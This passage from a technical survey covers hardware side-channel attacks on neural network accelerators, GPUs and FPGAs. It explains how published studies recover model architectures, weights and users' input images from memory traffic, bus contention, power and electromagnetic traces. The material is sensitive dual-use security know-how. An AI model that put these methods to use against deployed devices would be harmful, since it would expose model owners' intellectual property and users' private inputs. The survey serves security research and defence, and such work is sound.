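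In an output-stationary array, the attacker can find the filter size even sooner. The array reads one weight per cycle, so each PE finishes its first output after f² × d_in cycles. For this layer, d_in is 96 and the first output appears after 2,400 cycles, so f² is 2,400 / 96 = 25 and the filters are 5 × 5. With 10 × 10 filters, the first output would have taken 9,600 cycles. The attacker gets the stride from the difference between the addresses of the first two weights the array reads.

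Weerasena and Mishra tested the attack on simulations of six accelerators running LeNet, AlexNet, VGG-16 and YOLOv2, and recovered a single, correct structure every time. They got the same result on two small weight-stationary designs they built on an FPGA.

The attacker needs much better access than in the attack of Hua and colleagues because the relevant wires are inside the chip. Weerasena and Mishra suggest reaching them with a hardware trojan or microscopic probes. In the FPGA experiment, they added two trojans to the design themselves. Compromised firmware or a compromised operating system could read some of the same counts from the chip's performance counters. The attacker also has to know the number of PEs, how the chip assigns work to them and the size of the network's input.

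For AlexNet, a trojan would only save the attacker from training 24 small networks, which hardly justifies inserting one. It would be more useful against a network without repeated modules, where the number of candidate structures could multiply from layer to layer, or for an attacker who needs the true structure to recover the weights.

### GPUs add noise

The equations work less well on a GPU. Its caches absorb part of the traffic, so the number of bytes on the memory bus no longer matches the sizes of the layers. Its software libraries also select at run time from several methods for computing a convolution. A layer can become one kernel (a program that runs on the GPU) or several, so the attacker may not know how many layers there are.

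*DeepSniffer* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2020) deals with this noise by training a model to recognize layers. For each kernel, the attacker records the running time and the number of bytes read and written. The model translates the sequence of measurements into a sequence of layer types, such as convolution or pooling. Using the whole sequence helps because designers tend to put certain layers after others. The attacker works out the connections and sizes afterwards, so a poor size estimate doesn't prevent the model from identifying a layer's type.

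With only times and volumes, the attack could reconstruct networks whose layers form a simple chain. For networks with branches, it also needed the addresses. It never needed the data, so encrypting the data would not have stopped the attack. On the GDDR5 memory that Hu and colleagues considered, the addresses are easier to record than the data because they change at a lower frequency.

They tested how useful the stolen structure was by making adversarial inputs, which are images with small changes that cause a network to misclassify them. An attacker can develop such images on a substitute network and then try them on the victim. With the extracted structure, 75.9% of the attempts succeeded even though the structure contained some errors, compared with 14.6% to 25.5% when the substitutes had other structures.

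*Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of analysis to networks that software has optimized before they run.

### Memory inside the package

All the bus attacks above assume that the attacker can reach the wires. High-bandwidth memory is in the same package as the processor, so an attacker would have to open the package without breaking the accelerator and then connect to very fine wires while the accelerator is running.

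That is difficult but perhaps not impossible. Weerasena and Mishra cite researchers who used focused ion beams to extract data from buses inside chips, and others who used optical probes to read the decryption keys of a 28-nanometre FPGA. These results come from other kinds of chips, so they don't show what an attack on high-bandwidth memory would cost.

The effort required also matters less if the attacker has to extract the model's structure only once. Hu and colleagues point out that somebody who extracts it from one device can use it against every other device that runs the same model. This helps an attacker who can buy such a device, but not one whose target runs only in its owner's data centre.

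In-package memory also leaves other connections outside the package, including the link to the host computer and the links between accelerators. In Hu and colleagues' bus attack, the attacker times each kernel by watching control messages on the link between the CPU and GPU. Those messages would be just as visible if the GPU's memory were in its package.

### Measuring a neighbour's traffic without a probe

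An attacker who shares a memory connection with the victim may not need a probe. The attacker's program continuously transfers its own data and measures how fast it arrives. When the victim loads a tile, the two compete for the connection and the attacker's transfers slow down. The attacker records these slowdowns to get a rough graph of the victim's memory use over time.

*Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* (Banerjee, Wei and colleagues, 2021) found that such a graph can reveal the model structure even though it contains no addresses or data. Each tile causes a burst of traffic, and the size and spacing of the bursts depend on the tile size, which the software chooses to suit the layer. The side channel still works if the accelerator encrypts data and addresses, and Banerjee and colleagues argue that it exists whatever type of memory the accelerator uses. In-package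 memory would therefore not remove it if two customers shared the accelerator.

The schedule is fixed, and there are a limited number of sensible ways to divide a layer into tiles. The attacker can therefore run many different layers on an identical accelerator beforehand, record the memory traffic pattern of each, and train a classifier to recognize layers by their patterns.

Banerjee and colleagues tested this with six image-recognition networks on an open-source accelerator they built on an FPGA. When they told the classifier where each layer began and ended, it identified 95.3% of the layers correctly. Layer duration alone was enough to identify 82.6%, so the bursts added useful but limited information.

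Finding the layer boundaries was harder. For AlexNet, VGG-11 and VGG-16, every boundary the software marked was real. For ResNet-50, which has many short and similar layers, only a third of the marked boundaries were real. Repetition helped Hua and colleagues with SqueezeNet, but here it makes boundaries harder to find because, without addresses, two identical layers in a row look much like one long layer.

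The experiment also gave the attacker less noisy measurements than a neighbouring customer would presumably get. Banerjee and colleagues added a counter to the accelerator that recorded the victim's reads exactly, rather than measuring contention, and checked it 250,000 times per second, or once every 400 clock cycles. This setup represents an attack by a malicious hypervisor, the software a cloud provider uses to divide a machine between customers. They describe an attack by a neighbouring customer but don't demonstrate it.

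Attackers could also try contention attacks on phones and similar devices, where the CPU, the GPU and any accelerator often share memory. Alexander Cieslewicz's master's thesis at the Colorado School of Mines proposes such an attack on neural networks running on these chips, because earlier attacks assumed a high level of access to the target.

### Shared GPUs and the links between them

Customers can share a GPU by taking turns. In the *Leaky DNN* attack, covered in a survey by Mohammadi and colleagues, a spy program measures delays when the GPU switches between the spy and the victim, and uses them to infer layer types and sizes. The attack targets training, when the victim runs the same layers repeatedly and the spy can measure them many times.

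Giving each customer a separate GPU prevents this, but the GPUs may still share a connection. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) found two sources of leakage in NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between GPUs. A spy can time its own transfers over a link that the victim is also using, or read performance counters that add up the traffic of all programs on the link.

The spy could tell which of 18 applications, including several deep-learning models, was running on another GPU. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false identifications, was 97.8%. Picking one of 18 programs the attacker has already measured is much easier than reconstructing an unfamiliar network. The attack would identify a customer's model only if the attacker had measured that model beforehand.

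Zhang and colleagues also found leakage between separate virtual machines on Google Cloud. The spy could not create contention there, so it relied on the counters. An Nvidia driver update can restrict access to them, but cloud customers could install an older driver on their own virtual machine, regardless of which driver the victim used. Zhang and colleagues identified which 3D character another customer was rendering, with an F1 score above 88%. They did not test neural networks across virtual machines. All their experiments used P100 and V100 GPUs, which are several generations old, and they left newer versions of NVLink for later work.

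How serious such attacks are depends on what the owner wants to protect. *CloakLM* (2026), a defence against the theft of models from GPU memory, excludes timing attacks by neighbouring customers from its scope because they reveal only coarse properties such as a model's size or architecture. This makes sense if the weights are the main secret, but it does not help a company that wants to keep the architecture private.

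The most recent work on contention is mostly about users. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) consider two customers with separate GPUs in one server. The GPUs have no NVLink between them, but both can use the server's main memory. The attacker's GPU repeatedly reads its own data from that memory and times each read.

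The delay depends mainly on how many different pages, or small blocks of memory, the victim uses. A unit called the IOMMU translates the GPU's address for each page. It stores recent translations, but when the victim uses too many pages, the IOMMU has to look translations up in tables in main memory, and these lookups compete with the attacker's reads. When the victim moved 4 GB per second within a small region, the attacker's reads were about as fast as when the victim was idle. Spreading the same traffic over a large region made the reads take about 80 nanoseconds longer.

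A language model that keeps some of its data in main memory causes such delays for as long as it is generating text. Song and colleagues could therefore estimate the length of each answer, and their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths. They could also often tell whether the model had refused a request, with a balanced accuracy of up to 95.5%, because refusals tend to be short. Knowing that the model refused reveals something about what the user asked. Detecting refusals this way works only for models whose refusals are shorter than their other answers.

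They tested five models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights but did not try to recover any model's structure. The attack requires both GPUs to use the same memory controller and the victim to write steadily to main memory. A production setup that sent data in short bursts leaked too little to measure. Even under suitable conditions, the complete attack failed on about a third of newly started victim programs, usually because the attacker could not tell where one answer ended and the next began.

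## Reading layers and inputs from power and electromagnetic emissions

If a chip keeps its feature maps on the die, an attacker has little to record at the memory bus but can still use a probe near the chip to record its power use or electromagnetic emissions over time. This recording, called a trace, can reveal the model's structure and, with more preparation, the image a user sent to the model.

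### What a layer looks like in a trace

An accelerator runs a layer as one long loop, so the layer appears in the trace as a short pattern repeated many times. On a 64 by 64 array, the VGG16 layer from the first section consists of 7,056 tile products of 128 cycles each. At 500 million cycles per second, and if the chip never had to wait for memory, the pattern would repeat every 0.26 microseconds for about 1.8 milliseconds. With half as many filters, it would repeat at the same rate for half as long.

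Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay, in *AI Attacks AI*, a 2023 study, looked for such patterns on NVDLA, an accelerator design that Nvidia released as open source and uses in some of its Jetson boards. To compute a convolution, NVDLA holds a few weights in place, feeds in new inputs for several cycles, and then moves on to the next weights. The small version they tested runs up to eight filters in parallel. Each setting of a convolutional layer changed the power trace in its own way:

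| Change to the layer | Effect on the trace |
|---|---|
| Larger filters | Each repeated peak is wider |
| More padding | More peaks of the same width |
| Larger stride | The layer finishes sooner |
| More filters, up to eight | More power for the same length of time |
| More than eight filters | The whole pattern repeats for each batch of eight |

For example, NVDLA runs a layer with 20 filters in batches of eight, eight and four. An attacker who counts three repeats knows that the layer has between 17 and 24 filters, and can get the exact number from the power drawn during the last batch.

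The layer types also look different in the trace. Convolutional layers have distinct, evenly spaced peaks, while fully connected layers have fine, continuous ones. Pooling layers are hard to see because they do little arithmetic. Mohammadi and colleagues add that an attacker can count the layers of a simple model from the repetitions in the trace, but that this is harder on parallel hardware such as FPGAs. On NVDLA, additions and memory transfers overlapped with the convolution, and an operating system was running in the background.

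### Classifiers trained on earlier traces

Gupta and colleagues automated part of the attack with machine learning. They ran 28 small networks with different settings on NVDLA, recorded the power traces, and trained four attack networks, each to recognize one setting. They tested these on 100 traces from the first convolutional and pooling layers of LeNet, a small network for reading handwritten digits. The attack networks always got the filter size and the number of parallel filters right. They were 99% accurate on the size of the pooling window. They were also 95% accurate on whether the pooling layer took the largest value or the average, even though the two kinds of pooling take equally long and their traces looked identical to the eye.

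The test was easy, though. The attack network for filter size only had to distinguish widths of 3, 5 and 7, and Gupta and colleagues identified other settings, such as stride and padding, by looking at the traces. LeNet's first layers also have few or no layers before them. A deeper layer's trace depends on the size of its input, which all the earlier layers help to determine.

*TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025; first published online in December 2024) demonstrates the problem with two small networks. Both have the same pooling layer, but the convolutional layer before it has 8 filters in one network and 32 in the other. The pooling layer in the second network therefore processes four times as many channels, and its trace looks very different. A classifier trained on only one of these traces could easily misclassify the other.

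There are too many combinations of layer options to solve this by training on every one. Kurian and colleagues count 5,528 options for a single layer: 5,000 for fully connected layers, 432 for ordinary convolutional layers, and 48 each for pooling layers and for depthwise convolutions, in which each filter covers only one channel. A classifier for the first two layers together would need more than 30 million categories. A 28-layer network has more than 10¹⁰⁴ possible combinations.

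### Matching one layer at a time

*TPUXtract* avoids this growth by making its reference traces during the attack. The target is Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator sold on Coral circuit boards, whose internal design Google has not published. The attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker runs the victim's model on the device and records the electromagnetic emissions.
2. On the same device, the attacker runs a model for every possible version of the first layer and records a trace of each. These traces are the templates.
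3. A program slides each template along the victim's trace and calculates how closely the two rise and fall together at each position. The best match gives the layer's settings and the point where the layer starts.
4. The attacker fixes the first layer at those settings, makes templates for every possible second layer, and repeats the comparison. The attack continues in this way until no substantial part of the victim's trace is left.

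For MobileNet V1, an image-recognition network with 28 layers, the best match for the first layer was a convolution with eight 3 by 3 filters and a stride of two. With that layer fixed, the best match for the second layer was a depthwise convolution with 3 by 3 filters and a stride of one.

The attacker has already reproduced the earlier layers, so each new template processes an input of the same size as in the victim's model. The number of templates needed is therefore the sum of the options for each layer rather than the product, or about 155,000 for 28 layers.

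The attack relies on the chip's fixed schedule. The attacker doesn't know the victim's weights and presumably builds the templates with different ones, but the weights don't affect the timing, so the template and victim traces still line up. If the chip branched according to its data, a template with different weights could become misaligned with the victim's trace after a few operations. The attack needed only one trace per template.

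Each layer took about three hours, nearly all of it spent making templates. At that rate, MobileNet V1 would take three and a half days, and the largest network tested, EfficientDet-Lite0 with 242 layers, would take about a month. Kurian and colleagues suggest trying the most likely settings first. An attacker could, for example, skip testing for pooling in the first layer, or assume a pattern of alternating layer types will continue.

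The emissions were strongest at 500 MHz, which Kurian and colleagues took to be the chip's clock frequency. This fits Google's advertised speed of 4 trillion operations per second if the chip has a 64 by 64 array, as other researchers had assumed. With each MAC counted as two operations, that array's 4,096 PEs would perform 4.1 trillion per second at 500 MHz.

### Branches in the network

Kurian and colleagues also attacked networks whose layers don't form a simple chain. These networks contain steps that add or concatenate two feature maps, and each kind of step leaves its own recognizable pattern in the trace. One of the two inputs normally comes from the layer just before. The trace doesn't show which earlier layer produced the other input, because the pattern is the same for all of them.

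For additions, they got around this by setting the weights of the preceding layer and of one candidate layer to zero. If the candidate was the missing input, the addition processed only zeros and its signal weakened. The method doesn't work for joining, which copies values without doing arithmetic on them.

The method also requires the attacker to change the victim's weights. Kurian and colleagues suggest that fault injection or carefully chosen inputs might achieve this, but they didn't try either. An attacker observing the memory bus can identify branches much more easily, since the addresses show which feature maps the chip reads.

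### What the 99.91% counts

Kurian and colleagues tested the attack on 18 vision networks that Google's Coral project provides for the Edge TPU. They measured error as the number of corrections needed to turn the recovered list of settings into the true list, divided by the length of the true list. Accuracy averaged 99.91%. It was lowest for ResNet-50, at 99.4%, and reached 100% for MobileNet V3 and Inception V3.

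The figure is therefore an accuracy per setting. The attack recovered 14 of 18 whole networks without an error, and the errors in the other four were small. In MobileNet V2, one of 308 settings was wrong, because the attack found 963 outputs in a fully connected layer that had 965. That error would hardly matter to a thief who planned to train a new network with the stolen structure.

The 99.91% excludes the weights, which the attack doesn't recover, and the connections between branches, which Kurian and colleagues assumed in these tests that the attacker had guessed correctly. A wrong guess about the connections did not affect later layers. They found that errors in a layer's settings didn't affect later layers either, but this may be true only of small errors. If the attacker got the number of filters in an early layer badly wrong, every later template would have an input of the wrong size.

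The size of the search is also somewhat uncertain. The published list of options has filters from 2 by 2 to 7 by 7, but ResNet-50 and the MobileNets use 1 by 1 filters in many of their layers, so the tests must have covered more than the list. A search wide enough for an unfamiliar network could take longer than three hours per layer.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker must have physical access to the device while it is running and know which software framework it uses. They must also be able to feed it inputs of known dimensions and load other models onto it. They don't need to see the victim's outputs or know the chip's design.

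The ability to load models is probably the most restrictive of these conditions. An attacker can load them onto a development board like the one in the experiment, but a manufacturer could lock a camera so that it ran only approved models. The attacker might then try making templates on an unlocked board with the same chip. Kurian and colleagues made their templates on the board they attacked, so their results don't show how well templates made on one device work on another.

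In the experiment, the probe was directly above the chip. *Kraken* (2026), which is mainly about recovering weights from GPUs, includes an exploratory test of whether model settings also leak from farther away.

Kurian and colleagues reported the vulnerability to Google. Two of them, Dubey and Aysu, later tested a defence in *Stochastic Training for Side-Channel Resilient AI* (2025). They trained models with interchangeable configurations that the device switches between at random, and measured less leakage on the same kind of chip.

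### Recovering the settings of the hardware

The Edge TPU uses the same array for every model, but an FPGA developer can build a different accelerator for each network, so the attacker may have to work out the hardware as well as the model. In *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025) attacked accelerators made with FINN, an open-source tool that gives every layer its own circuit. Engineers call these "dataflow accelerators", a separate use of "dataflow" from the one that describes which values stay in a PE. Each layer starts as soon as its inputs arrive, so once the pipeline is full, all the layers work at the same time on different images.

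This overlap makes it hard to distinguish individual layers in the trace. Lomet and colleagues instead looked for two settings that affected the whole accelerator: how many units shared each layer's work, and whether the numbers had 4 or 6 bits. The trace contained a pattern whose frequency was proportional to the number of parallel units, so it repeated eight times as often with eight times as many units.

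The attacker measures power remotely, with a sensor circuit on the same FPGA. Lomet and colleagues recorded 800 traces from each of eight versions of an accelerator running a five-layer network, and trained simple classifiers on most of the traces. From a single new trace, the better classifier identified the degree of parallelism with 99.7% accuracy and the number format with 93.7%. When they averaged four traces from different inputs, accuracy in identifying both together rose to 99.96%. The analysis took less than a second.

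Averaging helps even though the inputs differ, because they don't change the timing. Without it, the differences between versions weren't visible to the eye.

These results apply to a narrow case. The classifiers had only four degrees of parallelism and two number formats to choose from, and every layer used the same settings. The attacker also knew the victim's network, the tool that produced the accelerator and the full list of possible versions. But an attacker needs these settings to predict the power used by a given weight, and Lomet and colleagues point out that most attacks on weights assume they are known. In an earlier attack on AMD-Xilinx's DPU, a commercial accelerator with an encrypted design, researchers had to work out how the chip scheduled its operations before they could attack the weights.

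### From the first layer to the image

To recover a user's input, the attacker must examine how the signal's amplitude varies within a layer. The fixed schedule also helps with this, because an attacker who knows the order in which the accelerator processes the pixels can match the power used in each clock cycle to a place in the image.

In *I Know What You See*, Wei, Luo and colleagues (2018) recovered handwritten digits from the power trace of an FPGA accelerator. They attacked the first layer, which works directly on the image. The accelerator kept the most recent rows of the image in a small memory called a line buffer. In each cycle, one new pixel entered the buffer and the chip applied a filter to one small window of pixels. In simulations, the circuit that applied the filter accounted for more than 80% of the line buffer's power use.

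The simpler of their two attacks finds the outline of the object. Suppose a 3 by 3 window covers nine black pixels and then moves one place to the right, where the next three pixels are also black. The multipliers receive the same numbers as before, so very little switches and the chip uses little power. When the window reaches the edge of a digit, the numbers change and the power rises. The attacker marks every low-power cycle as background, and the remaining cycles form a silhouette. The attack needs only one trace and no knowledge of the weights.

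The second attack works only if the attacker could run images on the same accelerator beforehand. Wei and colleagues recorded the accelerator's power for 300 known digits and built a table linking groups of pixels to power readings. A single reading isn't enough to identify the pixels, because each cycle depends on 12 of them (the nine in the new window and the three that just left it), which have 256¹², or about 8 × 10²⁸, possible combinations of values. But the accelerator applied one filter after another to the same image, so the attacker got a separate reading of each window for each of the nine filters used.

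This still left many candidates for each window. Neighbouring windows overlap, so a program could choose the candidates that agreed best about the pixels they shared. Wei and colleagues measured success by giving the recovered images to a network that recognized 99.2% of the original digits:

| | 3 by 3 filters | 5 by 5 filters |
|---|---|---|
| Outline only, no earlier access | 81.6% | 64.6% |
| Table of earlier measurements | 89.8% | 79% |

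Recovering recognizable digits required comparing the overlapping windows. When Wei and colleagues averaged the candidates instead, recognition with 3 by 3 filters fell from 89.8% to 15%, even though the pixel values were still close to the originals on average. Most of the errors were at the edges of the strokes, which define the digit's shape.

Larger filters gave worse results because a window counts as background only if all its pixels are the same. This made every stroke too thick, and many digits looked like an 8.

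Digits on a plain black background suit this method well. Wei and colleagues also tried it on a mammogram, and the outline of the breast was clearly recognizable. That could reveal which part of the body a doctor had scanned. They acknowledge that the outline attack fails on images with busy backgrounds and colour images would require more measurements.

The attacker also has to know the image size and the structure of the first layer. Wei and colleagues argue that this is realistic because many products use published networks. If the network isn't public, the attacker would first have to recover the structure with an attack like *TPUXtract*.

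### Inputs on a commercial accelerator

Wei and colleagues state that their method doesn't directly apply to GPUs or TPUs. In their accelerator, each power reading came from one window and one filter, and every weight was 1 or −1. In a 64 by 64 systolic array, each reading combines the activity of 4,096 processing elements working on different weights and many inputs, so an attacker can't use a simple table to link it to a dozen pixels.

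More recent attacks record traces for many known inputs and train a neural network to reconstruct the input from the trace. Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology developed this approach on FPGAs. *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators* (Meyers, 2026) reports that they recovered images and sound from fluctuations in the chip's voltage, and that the attacks also worked on other devices and under changed operating conditions. In the best case, a classifier recognized 96% of the recovered inputs.

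In April 2026, the same group presented an attack on the Edge TPU in *Leaking at the Edge* (Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, 2026). They measured the chip's electromagnetic emissions while it processed images. The attacker first profiles the device by measuring it with known inputs, then uses a generative neural network to turn a trace into an image. The group trained this network with a specially designed loss function, the measure of error that a network learns to reduce. The attack reconstructed images processed by different network architectures. So although parallelism defeats the simple table of Wei and colleagues, it doesn't protect a commercial accelerator's inputs from an attacker who can measure the device beforehand.

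Using a generative network introduces a new kind of error. The network learns what typical images look like as well as how they affect the trace, so it can fill gaps with plausible details that the victim's image never contained. This does little harm with handwritten digits, but with a face or a medical scan, the attacker could end up with a convincing picture of the wrong person or of a healthy organ in place of a diseased one. The hardest test of such an attack is therefore an image unlike any the attacker used for profiling.

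An attacker often doesn't need to recover the input image. *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions* (2025) describes an attack that recovers only the input's category from the emissions of an AMD-Xilinx FPGA. The attacker trains a classifier on traces from inputs whose categories are known, and doesn't need to know how the accelerator works.

Someone who controls a model's training can make this kind of leak worse. Meyers describes a training method that strengthens the link between a network's answer and the power it uses, so that an accomplice can work out the answer by measuring the power. The method doesn't change the hardware, so inspecting the chip would not reveal it.

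These input attacks all concern images, sound or categories. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) extends them to a language model's prompts and answers, but the model ran on the CPU of a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer without the large parallel array of an accelerator.

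## Recovering weights when many multipliers run at once

An attacker who has recovered a network's structure, for example with *TPUXtract*, still does not know its weights. Correlation power analysis (CPA) can recover them one at a time from a chip with a single multiplier. On an accelerator, hundreds or thousands of multipliers run at once, so each measurement includes the power used by all of them, and the attacker has to isolate the contribution of one.

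### One weight on one multiplier

A PE keeps its running total in a register, a small store made of one-bit cells. A cell uses more power when its value changes, so the register's power use depends on how many of its bits flip.

Suppose a PE in an output-stationary array holds a running total of 20 and is about to add the product of the next input and an unknown weight. If the input is 3 and the weight is actually 5, the total becomes 35 and the register changes from 010100 to 100011, flipping five bits. If the weight were 4, the total would become 32, or 100000, and only three bits would flip.

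CPA uses this difference to test every possible weight:

1. The attacker runs the chip many times with different known inputs and records the power at the moment the register changes.
2. For each possible weight, the attacker calculates how many bits would have flipped in each run.
3. The attacker calculates how well each list of predictions correlates with the measurements. The weight with the highest correlation is the best guess.

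Here are five runs with invented power readings, each starting from a total of 20:

| Input | Flips if the weight is 4 | Flips if it is 5 | Flips if it is 7 | Measured power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 33 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 21 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 48 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 42 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 38 |
| Correlation with measured power | 0.65 | 0.98 | −0.03 | |

Five runs are enough here because the readings contain little noise and the table compares only three guesses. An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values, and with only five runs some wrong values would fit by luck.

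The attacker also has to know the total of 20, which depends on the earlier inputs and weights. The attacker therefore applies CPA to the weights in order, from the start of the sum, and uses each recovered weight to calculate the next total. This keeps the work proportional to the number of weights. An attacker who could observe only the final sum of eight 8-bit weights would have to test 2⁶⁴ combinations.

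The first weight in a sum is the hardest to identify. The register starts at zero, so after the first multiplication it holds only the input times the weight. Doubling a binary number adds a zero to the end, so weights of 3, 6 and 12 all predict the same number of bit flips. In *Power-Based Attacks on Spatial DNN Accelerators*, Li, Tiwari and Orshansky (2021) found that the correct first weight ranked only about 50th. They kept the 50 best guesses, continued the attack from each one, and chose the combination that still predicted the power well after three weights.

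### Noise from independent multipliers

Now suppose that n PEs run at once on unrelated data and that the power use of each one varies with the same variance, v. The attacker predicts one PE perfectly but measures the total. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the other PEs contribute noise with a variance of (n − 1)v. They contribute nothing to the covariance between the prediction and the total, which stays at v. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

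```
signal-to-noise ratio = v / ((n − 1) × v) = 1 / (n − 1)
correlation           = v / √(v × nv)     = 1 / √n
```

Over N traces, a wrong guess typically has a correlation of about 1/√N by chance. For the correct guess to score five times that, 1/√n must be at least 5/√N, so N must be at least 25n.

| PEs running at once | Signal-to-noise ratio | Correlation of the correct guess | Traces needed |
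|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no noise | 1 | 25 |
| 16 | 0.067 | 0.25 | 400 |
| 4,096 | 0.00024 | 0.016 | 102,400 |

Under these assumptions, parallelism is a weak defence. The number of traces needed grows only in proportion to the number of PEs, and a patient attacker can collect 100,000 traces.

Real measurements contain much more noise than this. Li and colleagues first attacked a column of three PEs on an FPGA. The formula gives a correlation of 1/√3, or 0.58, for the correct guess, but they measured 0.063, the value the formula gives for about 250 PEs. The rest of the circuit, the measuring equipment and errors in the power model all reduce the correlation. The attack still recovered all three weights from 20,000 traces.

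### Multipliers that share an input

The derivation assumes the PEs work on unrelated data. This is reasonable for many cryptographic chips, but accelerators save energy by fetching a number once and sending it to many PEs. If a fetched input is zero, none of those PEs changes its running total, and they all use little power in the same cycle. Their power use is therefore partly correlated.

Suppose the power use of any two PEs has a correlation of r. The correct guess then has this correlation with the total:

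```
√((1 + (n − 1)r) / n)
```

If r is zero, this is 1/√n as before. Otherwise it levels off at √r as n grows. This doesn't always help the attacker, because wrong guesses benefit too. If a wrong weight's predicted power has a correlation of q with every PE, and q is greater than r, the wrong weight has a higher correlation than the correct one once n exceeds (1 − r)/(q − r). With illustrative values of r = 0.15 and q = 0.21, this happens at 15 PEs.

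Collecting more traces doesn't solve this problem, because the wrong guess has a real correlation with the power consumption. Extra traces reduce chance correlations, but they only measure this one more precisely.

*Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (Brosch, Probst et al., January 2026) works out where this limit lies for one kind of array. Each processing element (PE) in the array computes one output of a fully connected layer. In every cycle, all the PEs receive the same 8-bit input, and each PE multiplies it by its own 8-bit weight and adds the product to its own 32-bit register.

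The first simulation of the array included no noise, counted only the power used by the registers, and averaged results over 10,000 runs with random weights. An attack on the first multiplication began to fail at about ten processing elements (PEs), and attacks on later multiplications began to fail at about 15. Beyond those sizes, some wrong guess had a higher correlation than the correct one.

The correlation of the correct guess fell roughly exponentially as they added PEs. For the eighth MAC in the sum, they fitted this formula:

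```
correlation = 0.482 × e^(−0.507n) + 0.393
```

For 16 PEs, the formula gives a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.25 if the PEs were independent. The correlation stays near 0.39 for larger arrays, but this doesn't help the attacker because wrong guesses correlate even more strongly. Brosch and colleagues attribute this floor to the register's limited width, though the shared input would also produce a floor. The formula is inaccurate for very small arrays. It gives 0.68 for a single PE, whereas a noiseless simulation gives exactly 1.

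They then built the array on an FPGA and recorded 100,000 traces for each number of PEs. With one PE, about 20,000 traces were enough to identify the first two weights together from 65,536 combinations. The margin was small, though, with a correlation of 0.79 for the correct pair and 0.77 for the best wrong pair. In the simulation, the best wrong guess reached only about 0.2.

With eight or more PEs, the attack recovered none of the weights. It failed at the same number of PEs even when the researchers gave the attacker the first seven weights of a sum, leaving only 256 possible values for the eighth. Using trained weights instead of random ones made little difference. More traces would probably not have helped, because with 100,000 traces chance correlations are only about 0.003, far below the values the researchers measured.

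These limits apply to an attacker who measures the power or emissions of the whole chip, and to arrays in which every PE receives the same input at once. Brosch and colleagues left out probes that pick up only part of the chip, but suggested that a probe covering four or fewer PEs might succeed on their FPGA. Arrays in which only some PEs share inputs, which include most large systolic arrays, remain an open question.

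### Isolating one column or one weight

Researchers had already attacked several processing elements at once, and their results depended on how the array shared its data. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021), a survey, describes an early attack by Yoshida and colleagues that targeted 20 weights on an FPGA. According to the survey, encrypting off-chip memory doesn't prevent such attacks, because the accelerator must decrypt the weights before it multiplies by them.

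In 2020, Yoshida and colleagues recovered weights from a 3 by 3 systolic array. Its nine processing elements worked on different inputs, so when the attackers targeted one element, the power consumption of the other eight was independent noise. They could reduce this noise by running several correlation power analyses in sequence. Brosch and colleagues consider this result consistent with their own.

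Li and colleagues also attacked a 3 by 3 array, but theirs was weight-stationary, and here the shared inputs mattered. After an input changes the sum in one PE, the input moves to the PE on the right and the sum moves to the PE below. In the next cycle, the same input therefore affects the registers of both these PEs, which are in neighbouring columns. The correlation between the power use of two such PEs was as high as 0.29.

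The attack failed on two of the three columns, even with 460,000 traces. It also failed on them in a noiseless simulation, which confirms that noise was not the main obstacle. It succeeded on the rightmost column after 20,000 traces. Li and colleagues say this is because inputs go no further than that column.

An attacker who owns an identical device with adjustable weights can use that weak column to break the others:

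1. The attacker recovers the weights of the rightmost column.
2. On the second device, the attacker sets that column to the recovered weights and all others to zero, and records its power for the same inputs.
3. The attacker subtracts these traces from the victim's. This removes the power of the rightmost column, so the middle column becomes the weakest.
4. The attacker repeats the process for the middle column and then the left one.

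This recovered all nine weights with 40,000 traces from the victim. The second device also has to supply a matching trace for every input at each stage, which comes to 120,000 for the 60,000 victim traces that Li and colleagues recorded. So sharing an input protects weights only if the attacker can't remove the other PEs' contribution from the measurement. Brosch and colleagues' array would be harder to break this way, since all its PEs receive the input together and none is an obvious starting point.

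In 2024, Gongye and colleagues attacked AMD-Xilinx's DPU and showed how much harder weight recovery becomes on a commercial product. They used electromagnetic emissions to learn how the encrypted design scheduled its work. That result has been useful to later attackers. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026), which is about recovering users' images, assumes that the attacker has obtained the schedule in a similar way or that the design is public.

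Gongye and colleagues had less success with the weights. According to Brosch and colleagues, Gongye's team recovered filters in the first two layers, but only those with one input channel and one output channel. Gongye's team set every input except one to zero, so that only one weight affected the sum. Even with two channels, the chip combined several unknown weights at once. Lee and colleagues call this attack the first attempt on realistic hardware, and judge it not entirely successful even on very basic networks.

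### Partial sums on a GPU

GPUs are harder to measure because their schedulers don't run each group of threads at exactly the same moment every time. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) was nevertheless the first to recover weights from a GPU. It attacked two of Nvidia's Jetson boards, which companies build into cameras, drones and robots.

No GPU instruction can compute a whole convolution, so the software computes it as a series of partial sums. Horvath and colleagues studied the compiled program to find out which weights entered each partial sum. They then used an identical board to find when each sum appeared in the trace. Finally, they ran CPA on one partial sum after another, using emissions measured near the chip.

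The difficulty depended on the number format. On the older board, which used 16-bit weights, each partial sum added one new weight with about 35,000 plausible values. Some weights required up to 20 million traces, which took ten days to record. On the newer board, 8-bit weights required about 300,000 traces on average and three million at most. But one instruction on the newer board could multiply four inputs by four weights and add the products. The attacker then had to guess all four weights at once, with 2³² possible combinations, unless three of the inputs were zero.

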